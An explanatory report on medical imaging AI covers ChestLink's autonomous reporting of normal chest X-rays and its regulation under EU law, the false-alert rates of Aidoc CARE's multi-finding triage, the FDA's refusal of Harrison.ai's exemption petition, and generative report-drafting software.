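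A hospital in Leiden, the Netherlands, estimates that its doctors spend three to four minutes on each chest X-ray. At that rate, clearing 85 X-rays would save four to six hours out of 50 to 67. The real saving is probably smaller, since a plainly normal X-ray should take less time than average.

The 99.1% sensitivity can also mislead readers about how reliable a "normal" report is. Of the 130 X-rays that ChestLink cleared in Denmark, ten (about one in 13) had some abnormality. That rate is tolerable only because nearly all the abnormalities were trivial.

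ChestLink gives better results in a healthier group of patients. If only one X-ray in ten were abnormal, the same sensitivity and specificity would clear about 253 out of 1,000, one of them wrongly. Specificity can also be higher in such groups. Oxipit (2022) reported 36.4% on 10,000 X-rays from primary care in Oulu, Finland. At a clinic in Vilnius, ChestLink clears about 80% of the X-rays from occupational health checks, according to Oxipit. With a specificity of 28%, it would clear only 28% even if every worker were healthy. Presumably a healthy worker's X-ray looks more clearly normal than a 69-year-old hospital patient's.

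### Larger tests

Two British studies have used far more X-rays. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, describes one in *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*. Sonam Vadera, a medical student in Birmingham, and colleagues compared ChestLink's output with clinicians' reports on 82,761 X-rays. The software classified as normal 9,821 X-rays that the clinicians had also called normal and 426 that they had called abnormal. The researchers considered 15 of the 426 disagreements clinically significant.

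The other study was prospective but tested a different product, Annalise CXR, which several English networks had bought. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran it in shadow mode for a year at five NHS sites. The software classified 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays as normal, and experts found 31 clinically significant misses among them. Storey and colleagues reported a miss rate of 0.05%, calculated as a share of all X-rays. For a patient whose X-ray the software classified as normal, the risk of such a miss was about one in 400.

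The table scales all three studies to a department that takes 1,000 chest X-rays a day.

| Study | Cleared per day | Left for radiologists | One important miss every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals, ChestLink | 85 | 915 | 1.5 days |
| British reports, ChestLink | 124 | 876 | 5.5 days |
| Five NHS sites, Annalise CXR | 197 | 803 | 2 days |

The Danish rate of important misses is based on a single patient, and its confidence interval extends to three or four such misses a day. The British rates are probably too low, because both British studies started from the radiologists' reports and so counted an X-ray as agreement when the software and the radiologist missed the same thing. The Danish pneumonia case would not have appeared as an error in either study.

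*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026), a review of 11 studies, concludes that such software is ready for clinical practice, but its evidence is weaker than this suggests. Only two of the studies were prospective, and the reviewers' own group, which belongs to Moscow's health department, conducted the larger one, with 575,549 X-rays. The review's table lists no false alarms among that study's 315,201 normal X-rays, which is hard to believe of any test. The review also states that ChestLink sorted 28% of X-rays in Denmark, but it sorted 28% of the normal X-rays and 8.5% of all X-rays.

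### Whether to loosen the threshold

Hospitals could save more time by accepting more misses. Plesner's group measured this trade-off in 2024 with another product, as AuntMinnie reports in *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* This time the group counted X-rays with only trivial findings as unremarkable, along with completely normal ones. When set to miss 0.1% of the X-rays with important findings, the software cleared 24.5% of the unremarkable ones. Allowing it to miss 1% raised this to 47.1%, but allowing 2% added less than six percentage points more.

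When the researchers set the software to miss about as many important findings as the radiologists' own reports did, about 13%, its mistakes were worse. It had critical misses on 2.2% of X-rays, against 1.1% for the radiologists, according to HCPLive. Plesner attributes this to radiologists taking the patient's symptoms into account. On this view, software that works alone has to be more sensitive than a radiologist to be equally safe. This weighs against the step from 0.1% to 1%, which looks attractive, especially given how many findings the radiologists missed.

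The Leiden hospital is also considering a looser threshold and is using old X-rays to work out what extra risk it would accept. Each hospital, as well as the maker, therefore has to decide on the operating point, as the English trusts did when they adjusted their own settings.

### Where hospitals use it

The clearest routine use is in Lithuania, where clinics such as the one in Vilnius use ChestLink for people who need a chest X-ray for a job or a licence. Another clinic, in Kaunas, uses it for employees, drivers and people going to work abroad, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*. Antanas Pempe, who heads radiology at the Vilnius clinic, told Oxipit that patients no longer have to wait for a radiologist to confirm a normal result. The examining doctor can act on ChestLink's result straight away, but Lithuanian payment rules still require a radiologist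 to sign off every report, according to Oxipit's account.

Elsewhere, ChestLink mostly works under supervision. Oxipit says it could clear 15% to 20% of chest X-rays in Leiden with a sensitivity of 99.9%, based on about 20,000 X-rays. The hospital takes 80 to 100 a day, so full autonomy might save its doctors 35 to 80 minutes a day. It does not use ChestLink autonomously, because a physician has to validate a diagnosis before it goes to the patient or the referring doctor. The Vestre Viken hospital trust in Norway began a pilot in 2025 in which ChestLink drafts reports on normal X-rays for radiologists to review. Its implementation leader, Line Tveiten, told Oxipit (2025) that the eventual goal is to use ChestLink without that review.

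These accounts come from Oxipit, which sells the software, and are unlikely to include hospitals that tried it and gave up. In all of them, though, the certificate alone did not let hospitals do without the doctor, a point that does not help Oxipit's marketing.

The Swedish imaging company Sectra (2026) agreed to buy Oxipit in March 2026 and completed the purchase in April. Sectra plans to keep selling Oxipit's products in Europe and to seek approval in more countries. Many hospitals already use Sectra's image archives, which may remove some of the installation work that delayed the English programme.

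### The arguments over autonomous reading

The hospital leaders who favour autonomy mainly cite workload. Pempe expects Lithuania's expanding screening programmes to overwhelm the department without AI. Willem Grootjans, who leads imaging services in Leiden, told Oxipit, "Autonomous AI lets us stop doing tasks we no longer need to do."

British law forbids AI from reporting X-rays autonomously. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, explain that the radiation safety regulations require a human operator to sign off each report. A report must also say what the result means for the patient. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may still need a CT scan after a normal X-ray, but software that analyses only the image can't take the patient's smoking history or symptoms into account.

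Nash and colleagues support autonomous reporting if hospitals introduce it carefully, but they identify problems that accuracy studies don't measure. Hospitals normally find reporting errors by having a second person review some of the reports, but this check disappears when no radiologist reads the normal X-rays. Nash and colleagues suggest sending a random sample of cleared X-rays to radiologists. At the miss rate in the Annalise trial, a hospital would have to check about 400 cleared X-rays to find one significant error, so a small sample would detect only a large rise in that rate.

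Removing easy cases would leave radiologists with the difficult ones, which could also tire them and shift their sense of what normal looks like. One of the younger radiologists in Vilnius said normal X-rays had no educational value. Nash and colleagues disagree, arguing that recognising a normal X-ray with confidence is a critical skill for trainees. They also cite a survey by the Royal College of Radiologists in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI.

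American radiology societies have opposed autonomy more firmly. In a 2020 letter to the FDA, the American College of Radiology and RSNA doubted that the agency could assure the safety of autonomous radiology AI without much stricter testing and monitoring. ChestLink removes X-rays from the queue by itself, so it would not fit the FDA's triage or diagnosis categories. Its maker would probably need a De Novo decision, as IDx did for its retinal software, or premarket approval. The FDA's reasoning about slow-moving retinopathy would be hard to apply to chest X-rays, since a patient with pneumonia or lung cancer may not have time to wait for another test.

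### Device classes and notified bodies

The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts devices into class I, IIa, IIb or III, in order of increasing risk. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Makers of class I software can generally certify it themselves. For class IIa and above, a notified body has to examine the maker's quality system and technical documents, including the clinical evidence.

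ChestLink is in class IIb, which is debatable because a missed lung cancer can be fatal. According to Oxipit, its certificate describes it as a "standalone computer assisted diagnostic medical device for chest X-ray analysis and reporting", which does not mention autonomy.

The certificate allows Oxipit to sell ChestLink across the European Economic Area for its intended use. It does not govern who may sign a medical report or what an insurer will pay for, because EU countries organise their own health care. A product can therefore have European permission to work alone while a Dutch hospital needs a physician's validation and a Lithuanian clinic needs a radiologist's signature.

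### The AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

A second EU law, the AI Act, has been in force since August 2024. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device that must be assessed by a notified body, so ChestLink and most other imaging AI are high-risk. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the resulting duties include managing the quality of training data, keeping logs, providing for human oversight and monitoring the product after sale.

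The AI Act's high-risk duties, which include human oversight, do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act requires oversight in proportion to a system's risk and autonomy, and does not explicitly require a person to approve every output. In its account of the Leiden project, Oxipit cites the Act as one reason why a physician must validate results. But for software that reports alone, auditing a sample of cleared X-rays, with the power to switch the software off, might be enough. No regulator or court has settled this for radiology.

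The duties for medical devices were due to begin on 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that the EU published on 24 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028. The technical standards that makers would use to show compliance were not ready. The Omnibus left both laws in place for medical devices, although it gave the machinery industry a largely separate route.

A maker that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline can also keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, unless it significantly changes the design, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Oxipit could therefore sell the present ChestLink after August 2028 much as it does now, but an improved version might need a full assessment under the AI Act. This gives makers a reason to postpone improvements or release them before the deadline.

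### One law or two

The trade association MedTech Europe wanted the AI requirements for medical devices to be part of the device rules. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), it argues that those rules are already rigorous, and that a second set of duties adds paperwork and may delay patients' access to new products without improving safety. The European Parliament largely agreed, but the Council, which represents national governments, insisted on keeping both laws.

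Supporters of having two laws can argue that the AI Act covers subjects the device rules barely address. The Medical Device Regulation requires a product to be safe and to perform as its maker claims, but it has no detailed provisions on training data, whereas the AI Act requires makers to examine their data for bias. Nash and colleagues note that some studies found chest X-ray AI less sensitive in patients from ethnic minorities, and an average sensitivity of 99% could hide such a gap. A single law for all high-risk AI also makes it harder for each industry to negotiate weaker rules for itself.

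"Double regulation" may be less of a burden than it sounds, because the AI Act allows one set of technical documents and one assessment to cover both laws. The Omnibus also lets the European Commission lift AI Act requirements that the device rules already impose. But until the Commission does so, makers have to satisfy both, which will be harder for a small company, as Oxipit was before its sale, than for a large one.

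In December 2025 the Commission proposed revising the medical device rules to make them the main framework for AI in medical devices, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent. If the legislators agree before August 2028, most of the double regime may never take effect. Whether patients lose protections would then depend on how much of the AI Act's detail on data, logs and oversight the revised rules include.

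### Who pays for a missed disease

Nash and colleagues find no established framework for deciding who is accountable when autonomous software makes a mistake. The instructions for most imaging AI make the clinician responsible for every decision, which makes little sense if no clinician saw the X-ray. Some people would hold the maker responsible and others the hospital.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive answers part of this question. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software. An injured patient has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. The court can also presume the defect or the causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the patient has shown that the claim is likely to be true.

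It will be hard to decide whether a missed finding makes ChestLink "defective". Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and ChestLink's maker has never promised to catch everything. If the software misses one critical X-ray in 600, as in Denmark, the patient's lawyer will argue that such a plain error is a defect, while the company will argue that the product performed as certified. The directive doesn't resolve this, and courts have yet to apply it to imaging AI. National law still governs claims against the hospital.

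### No European list

The EU has had no public list of AI devices like the FDA's. Independent researchers have compiled registers of CE-marked radiology products, mostly from information the makers supply. So nobody can say with the same confidence how many imaging products Europe has certified, or how many of those work without a doctor.

EUDAMED, the EU's database of medical devices, should eventually help. The EU planned to have it ready in 2020, when the Medical Device Regulation was originally due to apply. Four of its six parts became compulsory only on 28 May 2026. They cover companies, devices, notified bodies and their certificates, and market surveillance. Makers had until 28 November 2026 to register devices already on sale. The parts for clinical studies and serious incident reports are not yet compulsory.

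A hospital could learn less about ChestLink from EUDAMED, even if the database were complete, than it can about Scaida, the bleeding alert, from the FDA's website. The FDA publishes a summary of the test results for each device it clears through the 510(k) route. The Medical Device Regulation requires a public summary of clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, so Oxipit does not have to publish one for ChestLink, even though a patient can be sent home on the basis of its report without a doctor having looked at the X-ray.

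## Aidoc CARE and the Harrison.ai petition: adding findings to a cleared product

Aidoc CARE is a foundation model for medical imaging from the Israeli company Aidoc. Aidoc makes purpose-built triage products from it and sells those to hospitals. Each product flags only the findings that the FDA has cleared it to flag. In January 2026 the FDA cleared one that flags 11 findings on CT scans of the body. To add a twelfth, Aidoc would normally have to apply again. In October 2025 the Australian company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to drop that requirement for makers that already had a similar product on the market, but the FDA refused.

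### From one model to a fixed list

Older imaging software usually learned a single task from images that people had labelled for that task. *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (Innolitics, 2026) explains that a model trained to find a collapsed lung could not find a broken rib unless its developer started again. A foundation model first learns general features from a very large number of images, most of them unlabelled. The developer then fine-tunes it, or trains it further, on a smaller set of labelled images for each finding.

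For the body CT product, Aidoc locked the foundation model, fine-tuned a module from it for the 11 findings, and then locked the module. Neither can change, so the product doesn't learn from the scans it processes in hospitals. It sends the doctor a flag for each suspected finding, with an unmarked, low-quality preview image. The product has no flag for tumours, even if CARE could recognise them.

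Aidoc started with a tool it already sold, which flags CT scans showing three or more fresh rib fractures. Aidoc says it retrained the tool and added CARE as a "pre-training layer". The FDA received the application on 15 November 2024 and cleared the new version on 11 December. In a test on 308 scans from five US sites, the new version had a sensitivity of 95.2% and a specificity of 95.1%. The predicate was the tool's earlier version, so the finding and the users stayed the same, and only the training and accuracy changed.

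An alert for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, followed in May 2025. Innolitics lists its sensitivity as 92.7% and specificity as 92.8%. Aidoc then used this alert as the predicate for the product with 11 findings. Although aortic dissection has little in common with appendicitis, Aidoc argued that both are urgent and that both products only notify a doctor. Viz.ai had moved from stroke alerts to aneurysm alerts in the same way, within the triage category that its stroke alert created. The FDA received Aidoc's application on 17 September 2025 and cleared the product 112 days later, on 7 January 2026. The conclusion of the public summary describes both products as alerts for incidental pulmonary embolism, which neither covers. Presumably the sentence is left over from one of Aidoc's earlier applications, of which the FDA has cleared more than 30.

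AuntMinnie's *Aidoc secures new FDA clearance for CT triage system* reports that Aidoc combined the 11 findings with three older ones in a single workflow. In February 2026 the FDA cleared a second CARE product for four more findings, including collapsed lung and large aortic aneurysm. Aidoc said in January that it expected to cover all CT and X-ray work within 18 months, according to Imaging Technology News (2026). *FDA Issues Breakthrough Device Designation for AI CXR Triage Software* (Hall, 2026) reports that a chest X-ray version received a breakthrough designation in September.

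### The test for 11 findings

Aidoc tested the body CT product on 1,769 stored scans from six US sites. Three senior radiologists decided which findings each scan showed. Aidoc tested each of the 11 findings on 280 scans, about half of which showed it. That adds up to 3,080, so many scans were used for more than one finding. The table gives the results from the FDA summary, except for the last column, which is calculated from the specificity.

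| Finding | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alerts per 1,000 scans without the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel) | 98.6% | 98.5% | 15 |
| Abscess in the abdomen or pelvis | 95.0% | 95.7% | 43 |
| Appendicitis | 97.9% | 97.8% | 22 |
| Bowel starved of blood, or gas in its wall | 96.6% | 96.3% | 37 |
| Kidney stone causing a blockage | 94.0% | 96.9% | 31 |
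| Small bowel obstruction | 95.5% | 96.0% | 40 |
| Large bowel obstruction | 97.9% | 99.3% | 7 |
| Spleen injury | 99.3% | 98.6% | 14 |
| Liver injury | 98.6% | 98.6% | 14 |
| Kidney injury | 98.6% | 99.3% | 7 |
| Pelvic fracture | 96.5% | 96.4% | 36 |

These figures are better than those for Scaida or Viz LVO, which each look for one thing. But they are somewhat uncertain, because each specificity comes from only 126 to 141 scans. For abscesses, the 95% confidence interval for specificity is 91.0% to 98.4%, which means 16 to 90 false alerts per 1,000 scans without an abscess.

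Aidoc measured how quickly the alert arrived. The average was 45 seconds, compared with 10.7 seconds for the aortic dissection alert. The summary treats the two times as comparable, which is reasonable when a scan might otherwise wait much longer in the queue. Like other makers of triage software, Aidoc did not have to show that radiologists read scans better or that patients were treated sooner.

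### How false alerts add up

The specificities in the table answer the question of how often the product wrongly flags one particular finding. A radiologist is more likely to care how often a scan with none of the 11 findings triggers any alert at all. If the errors are independent of one another,

share of clean scans with a false alert = 1 − (s₁ × s₂ × … × s₁₁),

where each s is the specificity for one finding. With 98% for every finding, this gives 1 − 0.98¹¹, or about 20%. With the actual figures it is about 24%. Aidoc advertises a mean specificity of 98%, but the average in the table is 97.6%, and over 11 findings that small difference matters.

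The errors may well not be independent. A scan blurred by movement, for example, might trigger several false alerts at once. The share of clean scans with at least one false alert would be 4.3% if the alerts clustered as much as possible and 26.6% if they never occurred together. Either way, there would be about 266 false alerts per 1,000 clean scans. That total assumes the test's specificities apply to clean scans, but they may be too low, because many of the scans without a given finding showed some other disease.

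If each of the 11 findings were present in 1% of a hospital's scans (an invented figure, and the true rates will vary), the product would send about 107 correct alerts and 263 false ones per 1,000 scans, so about seven in ten alerts would be wrong. Doctors can dismiss a false alert quickly, but if they dismiss most alerts, they may start doing so without looking properly.

Aidoc also tested four other settings, which trade sensitivity against specificity. The table compares the two extremes with the default.

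| Setting | Average sensitivity | Average specificity | Clean scans with a false alert, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive | 98.5% | 92.8% | 56% |
| Default | 97.1% | 97.6% | 24% |
| Most specific | 92.1% | 99.7% | 3.5% |

At the most specific setting, seven of the findings had no false alerts in the test. The test included so few scans that the true false-alert rate for each could still be 2% or 3%, so 3.5% is probably too optimistic. But a hospital could clearly avoid most false alerts if it accepted a few more misses. This may be a good trade for triage, since a radiologist reads every scan.

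Aidoc claims on its website that CARE produces roughly ten times fewer false alerts than the previous generation of single-finding products. The FDA's figures suggest a smaller improvement. CARE wrongly flags an average of 2.4% of scans per finding, while Scaida and Viz LVO wrongly flagged 10% to 11%, four or five times as many. For a tenfold improvement, the older products would have needed a specificity of about 76%, below the 80% target that makers commonly set. Aidoc may have used another measure or another comparison. CARE's 11 findings together also produce more false alerts per scan than one older product did. However, 11 separate products, each with a specificity of 89%, would produce far more, with a false alert on about 72% of clean scans.

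None of these percentages measures the rate of false alerts per scan in ordinary use. The closest figure comes from the LungIMPACT trial, where the software's findings differed from the human report on 30% of chest X-rays. Most of the differences that experts reviewed needed no action.

### Other multi-finding products, and what makers call them

a2z Radiology AI got a long list of findings cleared through one application before Aidoc did. On 24 November 2025 the FDA cleared its product a2z-Unified-Triage, which flags seven urgent findings on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. The company's founders call the technology a "generalist system", according to Innolitics, but the FDA summary describes only "deep learning algorithms".

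DeepHealth's chest X-ray product is different because it shows the radiologist where a suspected abnormality is, which puts it in the detection category. The company announced the FDA clearance in September 2026. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes the product as built on a foundation model. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) lists lung nodules, collapsed lung and abnormalities in the space between the lungs among the product's findings.

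FDA summaries rarely mention that a product contains a foundation model. By 1 May 2026, Innolitics had found the phrase "foundation model" in only two summaries, both for CARE products. Four others mentioned a technique associated with foundation models. Innolitics inferred a connection for eight more from press releases and research papers, but that group is loosely defined and includes, for example, Paige Prostate, which Innolitics itself says runs on an older design.

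The CARE rib-fracture alert is a clearer case. Aidoc announced it as "powered by" its foundation model, while the FDA summary describes it as an "artificial intelligence algorithm with database of images". Innolitics, which advises companies on FDA applications, thinks makers choose familiar terms on purpose, because it is easier to show substantial equivalence for a product described like its predicate, and a vague summary reveals less to competitors.

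The omission may not matter much for a locked product with a fixed list of findings, because the FDA can test each finding whatever the product is built on. It matters more when judging whether a company's experience with one product is relevant to its next, which was the main question in the dispute over Harrison.ai's petition.

### What Harrison.ai asked for

Fine-tuning makes it cheaper for a company to develop software that detects another finding, but the company still has to collect scans, pay radiologists to label them and apply to the FDA. Harrison.ai wanted to remove the need to apply. Its subsidiary Annalise.ai supplies the chest X-ray tool that six English imaging networks chose, and that tool can detect more than 120 findings. In the United States, Harrison.ai has nine clearances that cover 13 findings on chest X-rays and head CTs.

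The petition covered triage, detection and diagnosis software. It would let a maker with at least one clearance launch further products without a new 510(k), under the conditions in FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025). A triage clearance would exempt only further triage products. A clearance for detection, diagnosis or both combined would exempt further products of any of those three types. The affected categories made up about 15% of the clearances on the FDA's AI list, according to *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*.

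In return, makers would have to monitor each exempt product's performance after launch and let users export its results and read its instructions on screen. They could supply it only to sites that trained their staff on it and whose main users could interpret the images without it. The existing requirements for each category, including those on testing, would still apply, but the FDA would no longer check the test results before sale.

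Harrison.ai mainly argued that American patients were missing out. Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* reports the company's claim of an "innovation gap" with Europe, where makers sell fuller versions of products that they cut down for the US market. Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* describes support for the petition from two other companies. The Spanish company Quibim said the rules forced makers to seek clearance for one finding at a time. Lunit, from South Korea, said that for experienced companies, repeating the process for every new type of lesion added little safety.

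The difference in the number of findings doesn't show that patients are worse off, because a product can be on sale in Europe without published evidence that it works, as NICE's review of chest X-ray software showed. Quibim's complaint also looks overstated, because the FDA cleared a2z's product with seven findings and Aidoc's with 11 while the petition was pending.

A list of 120 findings would be much harder to validate. If Harrison.ai tested each finding as Aidoc did, it would need about 140 positive examples of each, or 16,800 in all, and some of the findings must be rare. False alerts would also be more common. With a specificity of 98% for each of 120 independent findings, 91% of clean X-rays would have at least one false alert. To keep that share at 20%, each finding would need a specificity of about 99.8%. Proving that for a single finding would take about 1,600 scans without that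 finding and no false alerts.

Harrison.ai gave a reasonable answer to part of this problem, saying that an exemption would let makers use multi-finding studies, which are closer to how radiologists work. Such a study could directly measure how many clean scans get a false alert, which the FDA's summary for CARE does not report. But a maker could run one without an exemption and submit it to the FDA.

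### The American College of Radiology's conditions

The American College of Radiology neither endorsed the petition nor asked the FDA to reject it. Its *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (February 2026) listed ten changes the college would want if the FDA granted the exemption. The most important would have made the exemption much narrower.

The College wanted a maker's earlier clearance to be relevant to the new product. Both products should be of the same type and use the same or closely related imaging. A clearance for chest X-rays should not exempt software for chest CT, but experience with chest CT could count towards abdominal CT. The technology should also carry similar risks. A clearance for a conventional single-task model should not exempt a product that runs on a broad foundation model, unless the new product did a similarly specific task. The FDA could not easily apply this condition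 if makers kept describing everything as "deep learning".

As another condition, the College asked for a public summary of each exempt product, of the maker's monitoring plan and of the monitoring results. Exempt products would have no 510(k) summary, which is the main public source on how a product performs. Without CARE's summary, nobody outside Aidoc could have done the false-alert calculation.

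It also wanted makers to take part in an independent national registry that compares a product's performance across hospitals. The College runs such a registry, so it had an interest in the outcome, but its criticism of the present system is hard to dismiss. The FDA relies heavily on people reporting problems, and a radiologist who disagrees with the software usually writes the correct finding in the report without telling anyone that the software was wrong.

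Radiologists who wrote to the College worried that hospitals would have to take over the checking the FDA had given up, without extra payment. A large hospital might manage this, but a small practice would have to trust the manufacturer. Exempt products might also have trouble getting a permanent billing code, because the criteria include FDA clearance where the law requires it.

One of the College's proposals would have made things easier for companies. It suggested that the FDA could accept tests of the software alone, instead of reader studies, if only people qualified to read the images used these products. The history of mammography CAD is a strong argument against this, because qualified radiologists did no better with CAD than without it.

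### The case against the exemption

The FDA received more than 45 comments, most of them against the petition. RSNA objected that the petition would cover new products as well as small changes to existing ones. A company that had succeeded with mammograms might know little about lung nodules, where the patients, images and typical errors are different. RSNA also pointed out that imaging AI tends to fail without obvious signs. A missed finding may look like a normal result, which makes it harder to notice than a broken scanner.

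The National Center for Health Research, a non-profit think tank, argued in its *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026) that monitoring after sale was a poor substitute for review. It said that drift is difficult to detect, and that many patients might already have had a wrong result by the time anyone noticed it. The Center also cited a 2025 study in JAMA Network Open, which found that many FDA-cleared AI devices had not been robustly tested outside the setting where they were developed.

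This last point could support either side. If cleared products often lack good outside testing, then 510(k) review has not been much of a safeguard. Opponents answer that a weak check should be improved, and that removing it would leave only the maker's own judgment.

Lunit praised the proposal for keeping out "unproven manufacturers", which would also have protected Lunit from new competitors. But RevealDx, which had received a clearance that same month and could also have benefited, asked the FDA to reject the petition entirely, arguing that monitoring after sale was not yet well enough established.

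### Why the FDA refused

The FDA can exempt a class II device from 510(k) review only if the review isn't necessary to assure safety and effectiveness. One factor it considers is whether users would notice a harmful change in the device before it hurt anyone. If the agency had not replied to Harrison.ai's petition within 180 days, the law would have treated it as granted. The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026, less than three weeks before that deadline. It argued that the exemption would be against the public interest and that the law did not allow it, according to Al-Faruque (2026) in *This Week at FDA*.

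The FDA mainly objected that one clearance is little evidence about a company's next product, because it does not show that the company is good at developing such software, or even that it developed the cleared device itself. Carey reports that the agency also said much of the work has to start again for each finding, including collecting suitable scans, deciding how to establish the right answer and understanding how an error would affect the patient.

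The FDA cited its own experience as support. Over several years, it had put every 510(k) application in one of the software categories on hold, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the applicants already had a clearance for similar software.

In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai argues that the same statistic shows the FDA's demands are unreasonable, since even experienced companies cannot meet them at the first attempt. The statistic alone can't show this, because a hold stops the clock while the maker answers questions, and some answers may only add paperwork while others may reveal that the product doesn't work as claimed. It would help to know how often a hold led a company to drop a finding or change its software. Harrison.ai suggests that the FDA track how often makers remove findings in response to its comments, which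 is a good idea whichever side is right.

The FDA also objected to the safeguards. Each maker would have judged the risk of its own product and written a monitoring plan to match, and the petition gave the agency no way to evaluate individual plans. This seems the weakest part of the proposal, because the FDA would have had to rely on monitoring in place of review without first checking that the monitoring would work.

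### What a change control plan can cover

The FDA suggested that makers could get some of what Harrison.ai petitioned for by using a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). A maker submits the plan with its application and describes in it the changes it expects to make to the software, how it will test each one, what results the new version must reach and what risks each change could bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release those changes without a new 510(k).

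A plan works best for improving something the product already does. Aidoc could in principle use one to retrain its appendicitis alert on more scans, if the new version passed the agreed tests. The plan has to keep the device within its intended use, so it would not normally let Aidoc add a twelfth finding, such as pancreatitis. It also cannot cover a change that the maker did not foresee. The CARE version of the rib-fracture alert has new training but the same finding, which is close to the kind of change a plan is for. Aidoc instead submitted a new 510(k) and received a decision in less than four weeks, which suggests that repeat review is not always a heavy burden when the finding stays the same.

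The plans are still optional. RSNA described their use as inconsistent and wanted the FDA to make them compulsory. It also wanted a way for both radiologists and makers to report when a product does not perform as expected. Innolitics says use of the plans is increasing. Aidoc's product with 11 findings has no authorised plan, according to *K252970 BriefCase-Triage*, an entry in a database of clearances. A significant change to one of its alerts, even an improvement, may therefore need another application.

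Harrison.ai welcomed the suggestion but said the plans do not solve its main problem, the amount of evidence the FDA wants for a product with many findings. It now supports other commenters' proposals that the FDA accept tests of the software alone in place of reader studies, give more weight to data from other countries, and count a radiologist's saved time as a clinical benefit.

The proposal on foreign data is the easiest to defend, as long as the patients and scanners resemble those in American hospitals. Annalise's software has processed many X-rays in England and Australia, and ignoring those results would waste useful evidence. Counting saved time as a benefit is riskier, since the faster reports in LungIMPACT did not clearly lead to faster diagnoses.

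Companies continue to add findings through repeated applications. Qure.ai passed 40 cleared findings in the United States in November 2026, when it received two more clearances for its CT software, according to *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA 510(k) Clearances (qCT Lung and qCT CAC)* (Pennic, 2026). Annalise's X-ray tool alone offers about three times as many findings outside the United States.

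## Cognita, First Read and Harrison.ai: software that drafts radiology reports

Report-drafting software is purpose-built generative AI that analyses a scan and writes a radiology report, which a radiologist edits and signs. In 2026 the FDA gave breakthrough designation to three such products: Cognita Chest X-Ray in March, Aidoc's First Read in June and a tool from Harrison.ai in November. The FDA has not authorised any of them for sale. Aidoc and Harrison.ai already sell software that flags a fixed list of findings, and they must apply to the FDA to add to that list. A drafted report can mention anything a radiologist might mention, so nobody can list its possible findings in advance.

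### From image to text

*Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, by Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, describes how Harrison.ai trained one such model in three stages. The company first took a language model and trained it further on radiology reports. It then trained a vision encoder, the part that processes images, on about six million pairs of images and reports. The encoder learned to match each image with its own description and reject false ones. The false descriptions were obviously wrong at first, but later ones read almost like the true one and differed in a clinically important detail. Finally, the company connected the two parts and trained the whole model on about 18 million question-and-answer conversations about images. Rare diseases appeared more often in these conversations than they do in hospitals.

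The finished model writes a report a word or part of a word at a time. The probability of a whole report is

P(report) = P(w₁ | x) × P(w₂ | w₁, x) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁, x),

where each w is a word and x is everything the model receives, such as the images, the patient's history and earlier reports. Each word therefore depends both on the images and on the words before it. This makes the text fluent, but it can also produce false statements, known as hallucinations. Radiologists very often write "no change since the previous examination", so a model may produce the phrase for a patient who has never had one. Harrison.ai tries to reduce such errors by comparing different sets of word probabilities while the model is writing, a method inspired by a published technique called contrastive decoding.

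### Why the outputs cannot be listed

Aidoc's body CT product gives a yes or no for each of 11 findings. That allows 2,048 combinations, but Aidoc could test the findings one by one. A report must also include where an abnormality is, how large it is and whether it has changed. If a lung nodule can be in any of six zones, fall into one of three size bands, and be new, stable or growing, there are 54 possible descriptions of a single nodule.

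Palmer (2026) points out in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* that drafts could contain thousands of different findings. Aidoc used about 140 positive scans for each finding, so a thousand findings would take about 140,000. Some diseases are too rare for anyone to collect even 140 positive scans. Louis Blankemeier, Cognita's chief executive, told Palmer that testing every finding "would be infeasible".

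False statements also matter more in a report than in a triage alert. A radiologist can ignore a false alert, but must find and delete a false sentence to keep it out of the patient's record. If each draft contained 30 statements, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, about 26% of drafts would contain at least one error.

### The three products

Stanford researchers founded Cognita, and Radiology Partners, a large American radiology practice, bought it in late 2025. Its software drafts a report on the whole chest X-ray. First Read also drafts text from chest X-rays and extends Aidoc's CARE foundation model, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). First Read's breakthrough designation covers only detecting and describing four life-threatening findings.

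Harrison.ai's tool uses the current image, earlier images, the patient's history and previous reports. The company announced its designation in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), a week after releasing a newer model, Harrison.Rad 2, for research.

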